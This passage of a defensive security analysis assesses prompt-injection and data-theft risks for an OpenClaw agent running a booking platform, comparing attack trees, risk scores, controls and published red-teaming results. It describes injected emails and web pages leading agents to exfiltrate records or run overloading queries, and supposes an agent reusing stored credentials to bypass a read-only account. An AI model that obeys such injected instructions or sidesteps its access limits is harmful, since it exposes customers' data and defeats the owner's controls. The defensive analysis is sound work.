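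The defence works well against the charge that the ratings are subjective, but it does not address Cox's objection. Two analysts could agree on every rating in the example with the $65,000 and $70,000 losses, and the matrix would still put the risks in the wrong order. Auditing would not fix this, because it finds bad inputs and the errors Cox describes come from the matrix itself. Replacing the grades with precise numbers would help only if the numbers were better than guesses.

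The developer can still use the matrix to separate the serious scenarios from those that can wait, and then compare the serious ones directly. Writing down what each grade means, in money and in probability over a year, would make that comparison easier and give an auditor specific figures to dispute.

### Evidence for the leaf values

Every likelihood in the OpenClaw study came from expert judgement. Asking experts for ranges would be one modest improvement. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) includes a template for estimating how often attackers would succeed at a given step with help from a language model. The estimator gives the lowest and highest plausible success rates, and their confidence that the true average lies between them.

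An analyst can carry such ranges through the tree. If the chance of manipulating the model is between 0.2 and 0.8, and the chance of then getting the data out is between 0.7 and 0.95, the chance of theft is between 0.14 and 0.76. That range is too wide to be a forecast, but most of its width comes from uncertainty about manipulating the model, so the developer would learn most by testing that objective.

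Published attack success rates depend heavily on how hard the attackers tried. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. Researchers commonly test such defences with a fixed set of known malicious prompts, or with automated attacks that take no account of the defence. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, repeatedly revising prompts in response to the results. They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

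Two of the defences would be easy to add to the booking agent. Spotlighting marks untrusted outside content, for example with special delimiters, so that the model does not follow instructions inside it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside content. In AgentDojo's simulated environments, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against each. One successful prompt presented the attacker's actions as a credential check the agent had to complete before doing the user's task.

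The score for stolen records depends on which figure the analyst uses. With the 1%, the analyst would rate the residual likelihood of the support email Low. Combined with a High capability fit, that rating would make the vector Moderate and lower the scenario's score to 6, assuming the other ways in were no easier. With the 95%, the score would stay at 9.

Neither figure is the malicious customer's actual chance of success. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power to find out whether a defence could be broken at all. A customer with little skill would not run such a search. But OpenClaw is open source and anyone can rent access to Claude, so a more capable attacker could test prompts on a copy and publish one that works. The attack would then require less skill, so the customer's capability fit would rise even if the booking platform stayed the same.

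System cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, can be another source if they include injection tests. A success rate is most useful when the card also gives the number of attempts. Suppose a card reported a success rate of 5% after one attempt and 40% after 50. If the attempts were independent, the rate after 50 would be about 92%, so a rate of 40% would suggest that attacks on some of the test cases fail however often the attacker tries. The analyst could then use the reported rate for a realistic number of attempts instead of assuming independence.

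### Why benchmark rates transfer poorly

A benchmark's definition of success may not match any leaf in the tree. StruQ, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues examined, comes with a test in which the attacker tries to make the model print a set phrase. A model that prints the phrase has followed an injected instruction, but this doesn't show that an attacker could make it query a database and send out the results.

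AgentDojo's success rate already covers both manipulating the model and carrying out the harmful action. An analyst who enters that rate under "manipulate the model" and then multiplies it by the chance of carrying out the action, such as getting data out, counts the second step twice.

A benchmark's average also covers many tasks, some far easier to attack than others. The developer needs the rate for one task, answering support email, with one model and one set of tools. Nasr and colleagues warn that even their own figures may not be comparable across defences, because they followed each defence's original test procedure.

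### Testing the deployment

Tests on the agent itself avoid many of these problems. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) adapts fuzzing, which finds faults in software by running it on many altered inputs. VeriGrey gives the agent an ordinary task, inserts a malicious instruction into the content that a tool returns, and records which tools the agent calls and in what order. If an instruction produces a new sequence of tool calls, VeriGrey keeps it and alters it further to make the malicious action look like a necessary part of the user's task. In AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1, VeriGrey was 33% more effective at finding injection vulnerabilities than a method that did not track tool calls.

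Zhang and colleagues also tested OpenClaw with ten malicious skills, which are add-ons users can install from a marketplace. VeriGrey found a working variant of all ten when OpenClaw ran on Kimi-K2.5, and of nine when it ran on Claude Opus 4.6. These results show that a persistent search usually finds a working attack. They do not measure how likely a single attempt is to succeed, and a malicious skill is a different channel from a support email.

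According to Aviatrix, a security vendor, researchers at Varonis showed in June 2026, the month after MATRA appeared, that ordinary emails could make OpenClaw send cloud access keys and customer information to outside addresses. This is close to the path in the booking example, with email as both the way in and the way out. The result supports treating the path as open, although we can't tell from a successful demonstration how many attempts failed.

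The developer could get a rate by sending test emails to a copy of the deployment. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) suggests a beta-binomial update for revising likelihoods in the light of incidents and tests. The analyst expresses the initial estimate as if it came from earlier trials, with a successes and b failures. After s successes in n new trials, the estimate becomes

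(a + s) / (a + b + n).

An analyst who starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure has an initial estimate of 50%. If 3 of 20 test emails work, the estimate falls to 4/22, or 18%. If none work, it falls to 1/22, or about 5%.

Twenty tests without a successful attack are weak reassurance. The true success rate could still be 5% per email, which would give a customer who sends 50 emails a 92% chance of at least one success. The developer would need about 60 tests without a success before a true rate of 5% looked unlikely, and many more to rule out 1%. Even then, the estimate would apply only to emails like the ones the developer sent. An attacker who studies the agent and adapts will send different ones, so the test set should include prompts from an adaptive search as well as copies of known attacks.

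## Comparing controls on the tree

A developer who has scored a tree can test a control before adopting it by changing the ratings of the vectors it affects and scoring the tree again. Often the score stays the same, because even if the control closes one channel completely, the attacker can reach the same objective through another and the harm remains as likely as before.

### Blocking sets

In the simplified tree for stolen customer records, every attack path combines one of four ways into the agent with one of five ways out. A blocking set is a set of vectors whose closure leaves no attack path to the impact. The four ways in form one such set, and the five ways out form another. If the developer closes three ways in and four ways out, that closes seven of the nine vectors, more than either blocking set contains, but the customer can still use the remaining way in and way out.

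The same reasoning holds for any tree where an AND node joins the objectives and each objective has alternative vectors beneath it. If at least one vector stays open under every objective, those vectors form a path, so the developer has to close every vector of at least one objective. The exception is a system where some vectors can't be combined. If the agent cannot write to Telegram while it handles support email, the developer could leave both email channels into the agent and both Telegram exits open, close the other five vectors, and still block every path.

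An analyst can find the blocking sets of a larger tree by swapping its AND and OR nodes, because a defender has to block every alternative under an OR node but only one step under an AND node. Adding "obtain the records" as a third objective, with a database query and an exported file beneath it, creates a blocking set of only two vectors. Adding a direct login with a stolen database password, as an alternative to the whole attack through the agent, means the developer also has to block that login, for example by refusing database connections from the internet.

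*ATM* (2023) presents a formal language for asking such questions about an attack tree. Its case study is Operation Dream Job, a hacking campaign recorded in ATT&CK, and one of the sample questions is whether an attack can succeed without evading sandboxes. If the answer were no, a defender could block every attack in the tree by preventing sandbox evasion.

The smallest blocking set is not always the easiest to close, because controls and vectors do not match one to one. Stripping web addresses from the agent's Telegram replies closes two exits. It is much harder to close the outgoing email exit without ending email support.

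### Controls on the theft

The theft of customer records scores 9 in the default deployment. Van hamme and colleagues find that the score stays at 9 when the agent's shell commands run in a container with no network access, because the container blocks only the shell upload. The records can still be sent out by email or Telegram.

The reported score falls to 3 with two further controls, a recipient allow-list and output sanitisation. The allow-list lets the agent send only to approved addresses, and the sanitiser strips its replies of web addresses that could carry data out. Every exit then has a Low likelihood. The customer can still manipulate the agent easily, but the theft requires both manipulating the agent and getting the data out, so its likelihood is Low and its score is 1 × 3 = 3.

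On the simplified tree, this result requires a control on the browser too. The browser runs outside the container, and neither the allow-list nor the sanitiser affects the pages it requests. If the agent could still put customer records into a web address and open it, the score would return to 9.

The developer could restrict the browser to a list of approved sites, but an attacker could still collect stolen data through a poorly chosen one. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, describes this weakness in Antigravity, Google's coding agent. By default, its browser tool could visit only certain domains, but one of them was webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and read the requests sent to it.

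The recipient allow-list has a similar weakness in this deployment, because the threat source is a customer. A support agent has to answer customers, so their addresses will be on the list. The malicious customer can ask for the records in a support email and receive them in the reply. The list would work better against a competitor who had not signed up as a customer. To prevent this leak, the developer would have to add a check that each reply contains only the recipient's own records, or read every reply before it is sent.

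The sanitiser has to remove ordinary links as well as images. Van hamme and colleagues rate the link in a Telegram reply as less likely to succeed because the developer has to click on it. But *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*, by the security company PromptArmor, points out that many messaging apps automatically fetch a linked page to show a preview, which can send the data without a click. PromptArmor reports that OpenClaw on Telegram has this problem by default. This does not change the default score, since other exits are already High, but a developer who blocked only images would leave an equally easy exit open.

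### An overloaded database

In the database outage, which the study labels IS5, a hidden instruction on a web page gets the agent to run a query that pairs every booking with every other. With 10,000 bookings, the query would return 100 million rows. Van hamme and colleagues assess this attack with a competitor as the threat source.

The two objectives are to manipulate the agent and to use up resources. Both are High by default, and the impact is High, so the scenario scores 9. Van hamme and colleagues find no applicable control on the ways in. They add three on the database side:

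- a time limit that stops long queries
- a check that asks the database to estimate a query's cost and rejects expensive ones
- a limit on the number of connections.

The time limit and the cost check apply to both the paired query and a full-table scan, and the connection limit prevents the agent from opening too many sessions at once. Together, these three controls reduce the second objective to Low and the scenario to 3.

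PostgreSQL lets an ordinary session change its own time limit, so an attacker could inject an instruction for the agent to switch the limit off before running the query. The developer could instead enforce the limit in a separate program between the agent and the database. The connection limit should apply to the agent's account, because a limit on the whole server would still let the agent use up the connections that the website needs.

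### A mistaken update

The accidental corruption of bookings, IS8, has no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel old unpaid bookings, and the agent's command cancels the paid ones too.

Van hamme and colleagues report that a read-only database account lowers the score from 6 to 3, because a wrong command can no longer change the bookings.

The agent could still bypass the read-only account, because the settings file in its workspace contains the production database credentials. If the database refused a command, the agent might find those credentials and try again with them. To make the control dependable, the developer would have to put that file out of the agent's reach.

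A read-only agent also can't cancel the bookings that the developer wanted cancelled. Van hamme and colleagues suggest that the database instead make the change provisionally and wait for a person to confirm it. A developer who expected to cancel 40 bookings and saw that the command would cancel 900 could stop it. This is slower than letting the agent act alone, but the agent can still do the job.

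### Why one database needs several controls

The table shows the risk score for each scenario with each control. Some controls make no difference to a scenario's score because they leave the easiest path in its tree open.

| Control | Database outage, by a competitor | Stolen records, by a customer | Mistaken cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Container without network access for the shell | 9 | 9 | 6 |
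| Query limits | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Read-only database account | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Container, recipient allow-list and output sanitisation, with every exit covered | 9 | 3 | 6 |

The outage requires a resource-intensive query, which can be read-only. The mistaken cancellation requires a write, which can be quick and use few resources. The theft requires reading data and then sending it out, and a thief could stay within the query limits by copying the customer table in small batches. The container doesn't help prevent the outage or the cancellation because both happen in the database, which the agent must be able to reach to do its work.

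A control on prompt injection could help with the outage and the theft, since both begin with someone manipulating the agent. The cancellation risk would stay at 6 even if the developer spent the whole budget on injection filters.

### The ratings behind the reported falls

The theft and the outage can fall to the reported score of 3 only if every vector under the controlled objective has a capability fit of Moderate or lower. A vector with a High fit cannot fall below Moderate, however good the control, and with High impact that gives a score of at least 6. The cancellation reaches 3 through the separate rule for accidents.

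For the theft, the malicious customer meets this condition if the exits require moderate skill. A competitor with Moderate capability would have a High fit for the same exits, and these controls would lower the competitor's score only to 6. The published score of 3 therefore applies to the customer, even though the allow-list is less effective against customers than against outsiders.

The outage score's reported fall to 3 is harder to explain. The competitor's Moderate capability gives a Moderate fit only for vectors that require high skill, so the score falls to 3 only if all three ways of overloading the database require high skill. That rating is surprising, because pairing every row of a table with every other is a common beginner's mistake, and the hidden instruction could ask the agent to write the slowest query it can. If the analyst rated the skill as Low or Moderate, the query limits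 would bring the score down only to 6.

These calculations do not contradict the published results, but an owner should know which ratings produce them.

MATRA's rule can also hide the benefit of a second partial control. Suppose one control cuts the chance of manipulating the agent to 0.3, and another cuts the chance of then getting data out from nearly 1 to 0.3. The second control stops most of the attempts that get past the first, but the combined figure stays at 0.3.

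### Comparing defences by cost in healthcare

MATRA scores controls by their effect on risk and leaves the owner to assess their cost. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, March 2026) includes cost in a similar analysis of a healthcare assistant. The modelled assistant answers questions from patients and clinicians, uses health records, and calls outside services such as translators and medical knowledge bases.

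Each of three goals has its own attack-defence tree, which is an attack tree with added nodes for defences. The goals are interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records, and disrupting access to records. Each path has a precondition followed by an execution step. For example, an attacker must gain control of what reaches the model before injecting a malicious prompt. An ordered AND node joins the two steps, because the second is possible only after the first.

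The scores for the steps come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate flaws in software. Its exploitability score is

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI.

AV (attack vector) is how close the attacker must be to the system, AC is the complexity of the attack, PR is the privileges it requires, and UI is whether a user has to do something. Each takes one of a fixed set of values. If an attacker can exploit a flaw over the internet, with low complexity, no account and no help from a user, the score is at its maximum, 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. Requiring an ordinary user account changes the PR value from 0.85 to 0.62 and lowers the score to 2.84.

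Nagaraja and Bahsi combine these scores as MATRA combines likelihoods, taking the highest score among alternatives and the lowest among necessary steps. They add the impact only at the root. Each goal has a high impact on one property, such as the confidentiality of health records, and this impact adds 3.60 points. A path with the maximum exploitability therefore scores about 7.49, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5 out of 10.

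Thirteen of the 15 main branches score 7.5, so an owner cannot use the scores to rank many of the risks. The other two are flooding the model with prompts, which scores 6.5, and intercepting a web session to interfere with treatment, which scores 5.9. Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute the clustering partly to their focus on attacks over the network, and argue that the change in a path's score after adding defences is more useful than the score itself. Because the impact values are equal, dangerous medical advice also counts the same as a leaked record.

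The comparison covers several groups of defences, called portfolios, against prompt injection that interferes with treatment. Any one of five preconditions is enough: a stolen user account, an infected device, a malicious authorised user, a stolen access key, or an intercepted web session. The cost levels run from 1 to 4 and cover engineering, infrastructure, operation and inconvenience to users.

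| Defences | Preconditions | Execution | Path | CVSS score | Cost levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | None |
| Tie sessions to known devices | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Harden all five preconditions | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Clean up and separate the model's input | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Harden all preconditions and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

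Tying sessions to known devices makes the infected device much less useful to an attacker, reducing its score from 3.89 to 1.62. The path's score falls only to 2.84, because the attacker can still use a stolen account or become a malicious user. Hardening all five preconditions works better, for the same reason that closing all five exits works better than closing one. But none of these defences removes a step completely, so no portfolio closes a blocking set.

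Human approval appears to add nothing once the preconditions are hard. Nagaraja and Bahsi see this as a practical advantage that helps an owner avoid paying twice, although they recommend approval as a last resort for high-impact medical actions. The score does not improve because the method takes the lower of the two safeguards' scores. If each safeguard stops some attacks that the other misses, having both is safer than having either alone, so an owner should not drop human approval based on this table.

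The paper's figures also suggest a portfolio it does not list. Human approval combined with the input controls reduces the execution step to 1.62. Since the path takes the lower score, that combination would reach 5.3 without hardening any precondition. In a second comparison, for attacks on the software that coordinates the assistant's tasks, controls on execution alone do reach 5.3, at cost levels of 2 to 4. Hardening the preconditions gives the same score at cost levels of 3 to 4.

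The cost levels don't show a portfolio's total cost, because each portfolio is given the range of levels among its controls rather than their sum. Hardening every precondition therefore has a cost of 2–3 and tying sessions to devices has a cost of 3, even though the first includes the second. An owner would have to estimate total costs separately to work out which defence gives the greatest reduction for the money.

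Nagaraja and Bahsi's rule for scoring the execution step can also make a defence look better than it is. They treat the step as easy if most of the preconditions are easy, and as complex if there is a tie. They call the tie rule conservative, although higher complexity lowers the risk score. In one of their examples, an attacker can choose between two easy preconditions, and a defence makes one of them harder. By their formula, the resulting tie lowers the step's score from 2.84 to 1.62, even though the attacker can still use the other precondition as before.

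The score for each step comes from similar published flaws in other software, or from looser analogies where no such flaw exists. Nagaraja and Bahsi chose this approach for systems still in design, whose settings nobody can inspect yet. They say that each node in their trees is a threat rather than an attack, and their baseline assumes no defences. A high score therefore shows only that an attack of that kind would be easy if the finished system had a comparable weakness.

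### Two design rules

Developers can apply the same AND logic without drawing or scoring a tree. In 2025, Willison described a "lethal trifecta" of features that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. These are the theft tree's three objectives once the analyst has added "obtain the records". Completely removing any one of these features closes a blocking set.

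EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft's Copilot, needed an outside email, company data and an image to succeed. As Zenity Labs explains, the attacker sent an ordinary-looking email, which Copilot later retrieved along with company data when a user asked about earnings reports. Copilot then put the data into the address of an image, and loading the image sent the data to the attacker.

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", also from 2025, turns the idea into a limit. In any one session, an agent should have no more than two of the following without human supervision:

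- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

The third property is broader than Willison's, so the rule also covers an attacker who corrupts the bookings without taking any data out.

Both rules are easy to remember and don't depend on estimating how often a filter fails. But they cover less than a set of impact trees. An agent that reads web pages and has read-only access to the production database could follow a hidden instruction to run a query that overloads the database. The query changes no records and sends nothing out, so the agent arguably complies with the Rule of Two even though its query takes the booking site down. The mistaken cancellation doesn't require untrusted input, so an agent with only the other two properties could still cause it.

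Deciding whether an agent has one of the properties also requires some of the same investigation as building a tree. The developer might think that an agent without email or a browser cannot communicate externally, and overlook the image that Telegram loads. Judging each session separately can also mislead the developer, because OpenClaw's memory persists. An instruction from a support email in one session could take effect in a later session that reads no email.

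### What the controls cost in usefulness

Each way of breaking the theft path takes something away from the developer. To close every way in, the developer would have to stop the agent from reading support email, web pages and files from outsiders. The agent could still write code and answer the developer's questions, but it could no longer handle support, which is one of the main reasons for having it.

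Closing the exits is less disruptive, though how disruptive depends on the exit. *Trust No AI* (2024) reports that Amazon fixed a data leak in its assistant Q for Business by no longer displaying links. The same fix would close two exits for the booking developer, with the minor inconvenience of occasionally copying an address by hand. Relying on the developer to spot a bad link would be a poor substitute, because stolen data can be invisible inside a clickable link, as it was in an attack on Microsoft's Copilot that *Trust No AI* also describes.

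Restricting web access interferes more with the agent's work. The *collection and exfiltration* page of OpenClaw's threat model rates the remaining risk of data theft through its web-fetching tool as High, because the tool can still contact any external address, and recommends a list of permitted addresses. Such a list suits an agent that checks the same few services every day, but an agent that researches unfamiliar topics would often need addresses that aren't on it. The modelled deployment does not include this tool, so a developer who enabled it would add another exit to the tree.

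Requiring human approval preserves most of what the agent can do but gives up much of the time the agent saves. A developer can approve rare database changes with little effort. If every support reply needs approval, however, the developer has to read them all, and may start approving them without looking when busy. It therefore makes sense to reserve approval for actions that are infrequent and hard to reverse.

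Of the controls, query limits would probably disrupt the booking platform least, since few support questions need a query that runs for minutes. The developer could run the occasional large report by hand or on a copy of the database. A copy would also protect the live bookings from mistaken commands, but it would still contain the customer records unless the developer removed them.

A narrower tool could reduce all three risks while keeping email support. The support agent would have a lookup tool instead of a database password, and the tool would return only the bookings of the customer whose message the agent is answering. A manipulated agent could not fetch anyone else's records, run a resource-intensive query or change a booking. For this to work, the tool would have to identify the customer reliably, since an attacker can forge an email's sender address, and the agent would have to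 lose access to the credentials in the workspace.

The developer could then use a separate agent, with no access to email or the web, for wider questions such as the latest sign-ups. That agent would still read some untrusted content, because customers typed parts of the database. An instruction in the "special requests" box could reach it, so the developer would also need to block any way for it to send data out.

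## What an impact-first tree can miss

An analyst who builds trees from a list of harms will study only those harms, and only the routes that fit under the trees' objectives. One check is to compare the trees with analyses that started from something other than harms. OpenClaw is a good test case because other analysts studied it in early 2026, starting from incidents, from ATLAS and from its code.

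### Starting from incidents

The *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation*, which MITRE (2026) published in February, covers four cases from the previous two weeks:

- **Exposed control interface.** A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces open to the public internet. The settings file gave the researcher credentials for connected services, and prompting the agent through its chat window gave full control of the container it ran in.
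- **Poisoned skill.** Researchers hid a malicious prompt in a skill, or add-on, and shared it on OpenClaw's marketplace. It let them run any code on a user's computer. They also exploited flaws in the marketplace to make the skill look trustworthy, and it passed 4,000 downloads within an hour.
- **One-click link.** A researcher built a web page that sent a forged request to the OpenClaw gateway on the visitor's own computer. A single click was enough to change the agent's settings, escape the sandbox and run shell commands on the host.
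- **Remote control.** Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer hid an instruction in a web page that got the agent to run a script. The script planted further instructions in future system prompts, so an attacker could keep sending the agent commands from a server.

MITRE's analysts matched each step to a technique in ATLAS, joined the steps in a graph and looked for techniques that recurred. The common ones were direct and indirect prompt injection, use of the agent's tools, and changes to its configuration. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls the techniques that adversaries rely on "chokepoint techniques". MITRE recommends using the frequency of these techniques to decide which weaknesses to deal with first.

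Four cases are too few for that, and all four came from researchers, who choose what to test. Closing a chokepoint may also leave some attacks open, while closing a blocking set stops them all. Prompts play a part in three of the cases, but the one-click attack works through a forged request, and the researcher who found the exposed interfaces could read credentials in a file. Even a developer who stopped every injected prompt would still be open to both.

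The table sets the four cases beside MATRA's nine scenarios for the booking platform.

| Case | Harms with a scenario | Harms without one | Does the route fit MATRA's trees? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed control interface | Stolen credentials, unauthorised messages | Stolen conversation histories | Prompting the agent fits, reading the settings file directly does not |
| Poisoned skill | Stolen credentials, leaked source code | Control of the workstation | A hidden prompt fits, a skill's own script may not |
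| One-click link | Weakened security controls | Control of the workstation | No |
| Remote control | Poisoned memory | Lasting control of the agent | Yes, through a web page |

The trees in the OpenClaw study include most of the harms but omit several routes to them. Every adversarial tree requires the attacker to manipulate the model, but someone who forges a request to the gateway, or opens the settings file through an exposed interface, doesn't need to do that. The analyst can add these routes by placing an OR node under the root, as with the direct database login.

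These routes may not be open on the booking platform. The one-click attack depends on a flaw in particular versions of OpenClaw, so the developer has to check which version is installed. The other route requires a control interface that outsiders can reach, and it is unclear from the description of the modelled deployment whether they can reach this one.

The missing harms are more serious, because rearranging the existing trees would not add them. According to PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces ATLAS case descriptions, the researcher with access to exposed interfaces could have copied the conversation histories of any connected messaging service. MATRA's matrix marks confidentiality as not applicable for both the messaging accounts and the conversation history. The matrix also omits the developer's personal workstation, which may hold saved logins, tax records and other clients' work.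 With the sandbox off, anyone who controls the agent's shell can probably reach them.

MITRE also lists data destruction as a technique and notes that OpenClaw can delete files without approval. MATRA has no scenario for losing the source code, because the matrix marks the availability of workspace files as not applicable. That might be reasonable if the developer keeps a copy elsewhere. Deleting the booking database is harder to place. It would take the site down, but the outage tree's branch for using up resources contains only three kinds of resource-intensive query, and a command that deletes a table uses few resources. The analyst could treat deletion as a severe form of corrupted bookings, but the developer would then have to look outside the outage tree to find one cause of an outage.

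MATRA also does better in some parts of the comparison. None of MITRE's four cases involves an agent that cancels paid bookings by mistake, and an investigation that starts from reported attacks is unlikely to find harms that don't involve an attacker.

### Starting from known attacks

The OpenClaw community maintains the project's threat model as a living document. *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, marked as a version 1.0 draft, combines ATLAS with data flow diagrams. According to ai-hpc's *Lecture 41*, a set of teaching notes, the draft lists 37 threats: six critical, 16 high, 12 medium and three low. Anyone can propose another. In *Contributing Threat Model*, OpenClaw promises to look at each proposal within 48 hours. Reviewers then check that the threat is feasible, match it to ATLAS and confirm its risk level.

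The project's scope is wider than the booking developer's. OpenClaw's *MITRE ATLAS framework* covers the marketplace's procedures for publishing and moderating skills, and the outside servers that supply an agent with tools. A developer diagramming a single deployment might leave out the marketplace because no data flows there day to day, and so miss the poisoned skill.

The same page says that nothing is explicitly out of scope, but it also says the document's purpose is to record adversarial threats, so the mistaken cancellation has no obvious place in it. The project's reviewers also have to rate each threat for OpenClaw users in general. They cannot know that one user's agent has the password to a database that a whole business depends on.

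Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss (2024), in *ADMIn*, make a general case for starting from attacks. They say organisations lack a systematic way to find threats to AI software, and rely on what vendors tell them or on haphazard lists. Researchers have already published many attacks, so an analyst can sort these into a taxonomy and match them to the stages of building and using a model. They think this connects the research to practice more directly than starting from assets does. They also argue that an asset-based method may suit the developers and vendors of AI software better than the organisations that buy it.

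Their diagram covers ten processes in three phases: preparing data, developing the model and deploying it. The taxonomy has three branches:

- **Attacks on data**, such as stealing or poisoning a training set.
- **Attacks on the model**, such as copying it or altering its logic.
- **Attacks on inputs**, such as prompt injection.

An analyst removes the processes that do not apply and considers the attacks on the rest.

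The argument about buyers is directed at STRIDE-AI, Mauri and Damiani's method, whose assets include raw data and trained models that an organisation renting a model cannot inspect. The argument is much weaker against MATRA, because the booking developer's assets are a database, a mailbox and customers, which the developer knows far better than Anthropic's training data. For this developer, two of the three phases in the *ADMIn* diagram happen at another company.

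Starting from attacks helps analysts find harms that nobody listed. An analyst who looks for data theft at every point in the diagram will ask about the conversation history, the saved logins and the test server, whether or not anyone named them as assets. The owner can then say which of these would matter.

### Examining each component

An analyst can also use STRIDE, the Microsoft checklist that STRIDE-AI builds on, to search the diagram one element at a time. The name stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. In a common version, the analyst considers spoofing and repudiation for each outside party, all six threats for each process, and tampering, information disclosure and denial of service for each data store and data flow.

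For OpenClaw's gateway, spoofing means sending a request that falsely appears to come from the developer. The analyst then asks how the gateway recognises the developer, and whether a web page open in the developer's browser could send the gateway a request. These questions can lead the analyst to the weakness behind the one-click attack without first thinking of a harm or deceiving a model.

Close inspection can also show that a control is weaker than its description. OpenClaw can restrict file operations to the workspace, so an analyst working from the documentation might lower a leaf's rating. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) found that the file tools did not properly check a file's real location, so an attacker could use a symbolic link, a file that points to another file, to reach material outside the workspace. In other tests, the model printed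 a private login key in full.

The STRIDE checklist raises many questions. If a drawing of the booking deployment has four outside parties, four processes, four data stores and 12 data flows, the checklist produces (4 × 2) + (4 × 6) + (4 × 3) + (12 × 3) = 80 combinations to consider. Many of the answers will not matter to the owner, and STRIDE has no step for deciding which ones do.

An element-by-element list also leaves the analyst to work out how the entries combine. The email theft would appear as possible tampering at the mailbox, disclosure at the database and disclosure again at Telegram, perhaps on different pages. *OpenClaw Threat Model* (Huang, 2026) goes through OpenClaw in seven layers and links threats to the code. An engineer reading about injection through messaging channels therefore knows which folder to inspect, but still has to work out how a problem there could lead to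 a loss.

*Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (2026) also sorts OpenClaw's threats by layer, but adds a scenario that crosses them. An instruction hidden in a workspace file enters the model's context, the model calls a tool, and the result stays in the workspace for later sessions. The scenario is based on OpenClaw's documented features, and the paper calls it plausible but doesn't claim that anyone carried it out.

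### Generating an attack graph

An attack graph shows what an attacker could gain and what each gain makes possible. MITRE's analysts drew theirs from past incidents, so it contains steps that somebody has taken. A program can instead generate a graph from a system's configuration. It needs a list of facts, such as which accounts can log in to which machines, and a set of rules like these:

- Anyone who can instruct the agent and receive data from it can obtain any file that the agent can read.
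- Anyone who obtains the settings file has the database password.
- Anyone who has the password and can connect to the database can copy the customer records.

The program starts with what the attacker already has, here the ability to email the agent, and applies the rules until they yield nothing new. If the database accepts connections from the internet, the program finds the direct login that MATRA's tree omits. It would then find any other machine that the same password opens. The inventory has to include those machines, but nobody has to name them as assets beforehand.

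A large number of possible gains need not make the graph unmanageable. With 20 possible gains, an attacker could hold any of 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. Programs usually avoid examining them all by assuming that an attacker never loses a gain. They then add each gain to the graph only once, so there are at most 20 to add.

That assumption fits stolen passwords better than deceived agents. An instruction in a support email may affect only the session in which the agent reads it. If the agent can write to Telegram only in other sessions, a program that doesn't distinguish between sessions will combine the two steps and report an attack path that doesn't exist. The analyst can prevent this by using separate facts for each kind of session, but this makes the model larger and adds work.

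Most of the work is in compiling the rules and the inventory. A scanner can read a firewall setting or a version number, but no configuration file records that Telegram loads images by itself, or how often Claude obeys an instruction in an attachment. Somebody has to find these things out and write them down. For one developer with one agent, that may take longer than drawing the tree by hand. A company with hundreds of machines has more reason to do it, because no analyst could trace every connection. Neither would find the mistaken cancellation this way without writing rules for accidents, since an ordinary attack graph starts from somebody's access.

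### Which gaps an analyst can see

Van hamme and colleagues argue that the layers of their trees make gaps easy to locate, because an analyst can see which objectives a new technique affects. This is true of many new techniques. For example, HiddenLayer's web page deceived the model by imitating the control markers in its input, so the analyst can add that technique under "manipulate the model" and check every tree that contains that objective.

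The one-click attack fits none of the tree's objectives. An analyst who tries to place it will see that the tree has a flaw, but only after somebody has published the attack. Before then, nothing in the tree indicated that some thefts don't require its first objective.

A reviewer can dispute a "not applicable" entry in the matrix, such as the one for theft of conversation histories, but the workstation has no row and so no entry to dispute. Adding techniques to the existing trees will not reveal that a tree is missing. Schneier's "unknown attack" leaves do not help either, because each leaf must go beneath a root that somebody has already chosen.

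One remedy is to read incident reports for what the victim lost, and to check each loss against the list of assets before looking at the technique. A first reading of the four OpenClaw cases this way would have added the workstation and the conversation history to the list.

Another is to have two people list the scenarios separately. Software engineers compare independent reviews in this way to estimate how many faults everyone has missed. If one person lists n₁ scenarios, the other lists n₂, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

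N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

If one person lists nine scenarios, another lists eight, and six appear on both lists, the estimated total is 9 × 8 / 6 = 12. Together they have found 9 + 8 − 6 = 11, which suggests that about one is missing. The formula assumes that each person's chance of finding a scenario does not depend on whether the other found it. Two engineers with similar training will tend to miss the same things, so the true total is probably higher. Someone who handles customer complaints would provide a better check than a second engineer.

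### When several agents work together

MATRA covers systems with one agent. Suppose the booking developer adds a refund agent that can issue payments but doesn't read email. The support agent reads customers' messages and asks the refund agent to pay when a refund is due. A malicious customer could get the support agent to request a refund they aren't owed. An analyst who examined each agent alone might miss this path, because neither agent both reads customers' email and issues payments.

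Truong-Le and colleagues distinguish the insertion of malicious content from its activation, which may happen later and in a different component. Here the customer inserts the instruction through the support agent, and it takes effect in the refund agent. Their taxonomy has a separate class for attacks that require interaction between agents.

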